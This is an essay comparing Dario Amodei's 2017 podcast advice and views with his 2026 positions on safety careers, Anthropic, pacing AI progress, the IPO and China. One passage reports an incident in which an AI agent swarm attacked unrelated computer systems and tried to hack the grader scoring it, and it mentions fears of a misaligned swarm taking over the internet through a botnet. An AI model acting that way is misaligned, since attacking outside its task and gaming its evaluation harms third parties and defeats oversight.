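Amodei said that a safety researcher needed a very strong background in machine learning and a deep interest in safety, and that only the machine learning background was in short supply. OpenAI did not lower its technical standard for people who wanted to work on safety. People usually met that standard by getting a PhD in machine learning, and he saw no reason for a young student who wanted to enter the field to get a PhD in anything else.

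Amodei was himself an exception, since he had done no machine learning until he was 28 or 29. He advised people who already had a doctorate in physics or philosophy to teach themselves machine learning rather than take another doctorate. They could then apply for an internship or for Google Brain's residency, which gave newcomers a year of study alongside its researchers. Some students left a PhD after a year or two, did an internship and got hired. By Amodei's account, Chris Olah had never gone to college, but Amodei warned that people without credentials have to prove more than those who have them.

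He wanted even people who worked on safety through mathematics or philosophy to learn machine learning. If they believed that nobody could make it safe, they should know enough about it to explain why and say what the alternative was. He was open to formal methods, since future systems might use neural networks to choose the steps of an argument and a logical engine to carry them out, and the logical part might come with guarantees. But he expected such work to go better once people understood how it fitted in with real systems.

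Jan Leike had moved in the same direction. In his 2018 interview, published by Wiblin and Harris, he said that he had gone to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to do theory, then joined DeepMind because he had come to think experimental work was more valuable. One of his reasons was that it seemed easier. That is a sensible way to choose a research project, but it doesn't answer MIRI's complaint that the easier problems may be the wrong ones.

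Amodei also recommended industrial labs over universities, counting OpenAI as one even though it was a nonprofit. The industrial labs had more computing power and were winning the competition for talent, and his kind of safety research had to keep up with the best systems. He admitted he was biased and named some academics who were doing excellent work, including Yoshua Bengio in Montreal.

The advice was right about where the most capable systems would be, but it left out that a researcher at the company building them may not get to decide how much of its effort goes into safety. Leike later led an OpenAI team, announced in July 2023, that was supposed to work out how to control superintelligent AI. As MIRI recounts, OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later amid mass resignations, and Leike said the company had cut corners on safety and badly under-resourced the team's work.

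### The self-test

Amodei suggested that anyone unsure whether they were suited to the work find a model in a recent paper, implement it in code, and try to get it working quickly. He said this was a good proxy for both graduate school and the test OpenAI gave applicants. A 17-year-old could do it at home with the programming language Python, Google's TensorFlow software and a graphics processor costing about $1,000. He had thought about a grant programme to buy processors for teenagers. A beginner might start with DQN, the 2013 DeepMind method for learning Atari games, check the results against the published ones, and then try to improve on it. He said anyone who found this kind of work painful would not enjoy the research, because it would take up more than half the job.

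Leike said this was the one thing in the interview he would have answered differently. DeepMind employed research engineers who were extremely good at getting models to work, which left its researchers more time for conceptual questions. Leike thought a future researcher was someone who kept thinking about unsolved problems in their spare time and could explain a new idea clearly. The way to find out was to try a research project with a supervisor. He also recommended publishing a paper before applying for a PhD, and choosing a supervisor who had time for students over a famous one who didn't.

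The two men disagree partly because they are describing different jobs. Later in 2018, 80,000 Hours interviewed Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, who had both left PhDs and become research engineers. Ziegler prepared for his OpenAI interview for about six weeks. He took a list of 50 important papers on deep reinforcement learning, read one or two a day and reproduced a handful, sometimes working 12 hours a day until the programs ran properly. He got the job and an offer from MIRI. He later helped to write the 2020 paper on using human preferences to train a summarizing model, so this route could lead to important safety research.

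But 80,000 Hours' comparison of Ziegler's six weeks with the six years a PhD might have taken is misleading. He had already been good enough to start a machine learning PhD at Stanford, and he spent those weeks preparing for an interview. According to the episode notes, he and Olsson also expected other people to be able to copy his path, but two successful cases aren't enough to establish that.

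AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and this has weakened Amodei's test more than Leike's. In 2017, someone who got a copy of a recent model working had shown that they could turn a few pages of description into a program, notice when it was failing without obvious errors, and keep working on it for days. Today they may have shown only that they asked a coding agent to do it. Enjoying the exercise is also a less reliable sign that someone would enjoy the job, since a person who loves writing neural networks by hand may be disappointed by work that consists largely of directing and checking AI.

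Leike compared research to training a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces examples while another learns to tell them from real ones. He said a researcher first needs to be good at judging work, and can then learn to produce work that passes. Coding agents have made it much easier to produce work. Reimplementing a paper by hand is probably still good practice, because people get better at spotting faulty experiments by running a few of their own. A better test of aptitude now would be to give someone an agent's version of a paper, with results that look right, and ask them to find out whether they are.

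## How do his remarks on OpenAI, competition and pace read after Anthropic?

Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five others. The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) describes all seven as former OpenAI employees. By the time Amodei left, he was OpenAI's vice president of research and had helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that came before ChatGPT, according to ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026).

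In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei gave his reasons for leaving. He said a group inside OpenAI held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues did. They thought models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers used more computing power to train them. They also thought this would not be enough, because extra computing power doesn't give a model its values. They trusted one another and wanted to work together. Fortune's editors summed this up as a wish to build "a more trusted model". Amodei mentioned no quarrel, though people who thought their employer was getting both things right would have had little reason to leave. He was also speaking at a business conference, as the head of a company that sold its models partly on their safety.

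In the 2017 interview, Amodei said in passing that he wanted to stay at OpenAI and keep doing research "all the way until we get AGI whenever that is". He was reassuring listeners about their job prospects, and contrasted himself with a colleague who had recently left to run AI at Tesla. He is still working towards AGI, but now as chief executive of Anthropic.

### Safety at the forefront

Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI "as an institution" thought people had to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety, and that a laboratory at the forefront would be better placed to build safety into the final system. His own advice to join an industrial lab relied on much the same reasoning.

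Anthropic's stated rationale also includes influencing its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure makes others copy them. In recruitment, for example, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits to a "real tension", because the method works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field.

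Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing other companies into both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and especially because Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still have some of the same influence. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes has.

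METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has written two outside reviews that bear on whether being at the forefront has made Anthropic's models safe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low in July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

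METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This is awkward for the argument from the forefront. If the models are safe mostly because they are weak, that protection will shrink as Anthropic makes them stronger. The reviews show that after five years at or near the front, the company could not yet give outsiders good reason to rely on its safety methods, though they don't prove that those methods will fail when the models are stronger.

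### When to slow down

Amodei was not trying to slow AI down in 2017. When Wiblin asked whether it would be good or bad for AI to arrive sooner, he said more time is always good on safety grounds alone, but then gave a reason to doubt that. Some of the hardest safety problems may be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI, in which case a delay only postpones "the crunch period". Wiblin compared this to a student who will write an essay the night before it is due, no matter when the deadline is.

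Nine years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the grader scoring it. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

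Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else.

Others asked for a pause in 2023, but Amodei still thinks it would have made little sense. He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models do show how things go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the danger.

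The 2017 argument supports this more than it conflicts with it. If the hardest problems become solvable two years before AGI, a one-year pause during that window would extend it to three years, while the same pause a decade earlier would only move the window to a later date. Amodei didn't draw this conclusion on the podcast, where he said only that delay might not help. He also said he didn't have much control over the pace of AI, since it was "happening at the field level", but by 2026 he ran one of the handful of companies that set that pace.

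The bacteria comparison is harder to reconcile with what he said in 2017. He was then arguing for research on weak systems, and his example of a boat in a computer game was far less like an AGI than any chatbot of 2023. He could answer that such research was worth doing but not worth slowing the field for. That position is coherent but much weaker than the claim that there was nothing to do with the extra time.

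Much useful work also doesn't depend on having a powerful model to study. In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The main reasons he gave were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, which reposts the passage on the forum LessWrong). Anthropic could have worked on securing weights in 2023, as well as on drafting legislation or training evaluators. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that the early years were useless for safety, because if they were, a company that shortened them did little harm.

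The rest of the November essay outlines a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will experiment with a shorter wait of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

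Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may be a substantial sacrifice for Anthropic, but the benefit to everyone else looks much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days. LessWrong commenter Roger Dearnaley thought the discussion of the delay missed other sacrifices in Amodei's essay, such as moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety.

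Lifland's larger complaint is that Amodei still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, far more than the American lead over China allows. He wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. The two disagree about how long the crunch period needs to be. In 2017 Amodei suggested it might be a couple of years, and his plan for 2026 works much better if that estimate was right.

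### Friends at other laboratories

Wiblin asked how the organisations building AI could avoid an arms race. Amodei said that OpenAI had written the human-preferences paper with DeepMind partly to get the two laboratories to work together, and that it helped that he had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while. He argued that when people at the major organisations are friends, there is less fear and uncertainty, and they can work out their disagreements. But he wondered how this would scale to many organisations, including ones that got involved only after seeing how powerful AI was, and he said it wouldn't be easy.

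In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin he hoped that personal trust would keep rivalry down. That trust didn't scale, partly because Amodei added a major competitor, Anthropic, to the field. Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy accepts the rivalry and tries to turn it to good use, which may be more realistic but leaves the commercial pressure in place. In September 2026 Amodei warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives".

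His proposals now rely on inspection. He calls embedded evaluators the key step because they let outsiders check that companies keep their promises, and he notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Some cooperation remains, but it is between rivals and falls far short of what friends could settle among themselves. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, and Altman said that month that OpenAI would reduce its own pace.

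### Getting rich

When Wiblin asked whether OpenAI would become incredibly rich if it built a profitable AI, Amodei replied, "Personally, I've no interest in getting rich from AGI". He thought AGI would change the meaning of money, and perhaps even people's motives for wanting a larger share of it.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Each founder kept between 237 and 241 million shares. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, valued each founder's holding at about $20 billion the next day, on top of roughly $280 million from shares each had sold.

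All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion in total at the offering price. If Amodei keeps his pledge, he will have about $4 billion left at the price Quiroz-Gutierrez used. But Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the timing, the amounts or who will receive the money. They also can't sell or give away most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, so nobody will know for some time whether they will follow through.

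There is some evidence that he does. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, as doctoral students, spent a car journey together discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Neither had anything to give at the time. Someone can also become very rich without intending to, particularly if he thinks that only a large company can stay at the forefront.

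I think his wealth matters less than who controls the company. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant sharing AGI's benefits beyond its owners. Anthropic has put shares equal to 5 percent of the company into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion a few days after the listing. That is an enormous sum for charity, but it leaves most of the company with its owners, and Amazon's and Google's stakes alone were worth about $316 billion. The founders hold a minority of the equity but 50.1 percent of the shareholder votes.

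### Peaceful times, and China

Amodei told Wiblin that a couple of years earlier he had often argued for building AGI soon, because the world was relatively peaceful. By July 2017 he was less sure, citing a year of political instability in the West. He wanted AGI to arrive in a stable political environment under intelligent leaders with reasonable views. He said the timing hardly mattered if the instability was a blip, but that it might be bad to wait too long if things were going to keep getting worse.

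China hardly came up in the 2017 interview. Wiblin asked whether there were other groups worth knowing about, such as government projects or anything in China, and Amodei, who had worked for Baidu, said he knew of none. In Amodei's November essay, China is one of the main obstacles to stopping. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

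Amodei's fear that a hostile state might misuse AGI is not new, but his political concerns have changed. In 2017 he asked whether the times were calm enough for AGI, and he was troubled by instability at home. Now he asks which governments will reach it first, and he relies on democracies to set a safe pace. He would have found that harder to say on the podcast, when he doubted where Western politics was heading.

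### A hypothesis he didn't mention

Early in 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he still held the hypothesis he had held "even all the way back in 2017", which he had set out in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In his account, clever new methods matter very little compared with the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculation stable.

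Amodei said nothing like this to Wiblin. He mentioned computing power as one advantage of industrial labs, but he didn't call it the main factor in when AGI would arrive. The dates are also less clear than he suggests. He told Patel that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, almost a year after the podcast. He also said that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, he gave the idea only about a 50 percent chance. His remark to Jeff Kaufman about scaling shows that he had the idea in mind in July 2017, but probably as one possibility among several.

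If safety work has to happen at the forefront, and the forefront belongs to whoever can buy the most computing power, then a safety researcher will eventually need billions of dollars, far more than OpenAI had ever received in donations. Anyone who firmly held both beliefs in 2017 had good reason to expect something like Anthropic, even if he wanted to stay where he was.

One reading is that Amodei has been consistent. He thought then, as he does now, that AI could be wonderful or disastrous depending on how people build it, that careful people should be among the builders, and that the last years before AGI would matter most. Those years then seemed to have arrived. The case that he reversed himself rests on his conduct. In 2017 he worked for a nonprofit, tried to bring laboratories together and didn't want to get rich. He now leads one of the most valuable companies in the world in a race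 that he considers dangerous.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) takes the second view of the September essay. He believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that every proposal in the essay benefits Anthropic and is open to revision if it gets in Anthropic's way. He expects a revolving door, because embedded evaluators will work beside people who earn several times as much and will eventually apply for the same jobs. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

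Amodei had complained in September that people accused Anthropic of regulatory capture whenever it asked for rules. The details of the November essay are a better defence. He wants any federal law to be a floor that individual states can build on, and he says that obeying it should not protect AI companies from being sued for the harm they cause. A company that wanted only to write its own rules would be unlikely to ask for either. He also wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which answers Karpf's objection that such monitoring fails without government force. But Congress has not passed such a law, and until it does Anthropic can drop its own commitments. It delayed a training run in the same month that it sold its shares, but it did not delay the sale.
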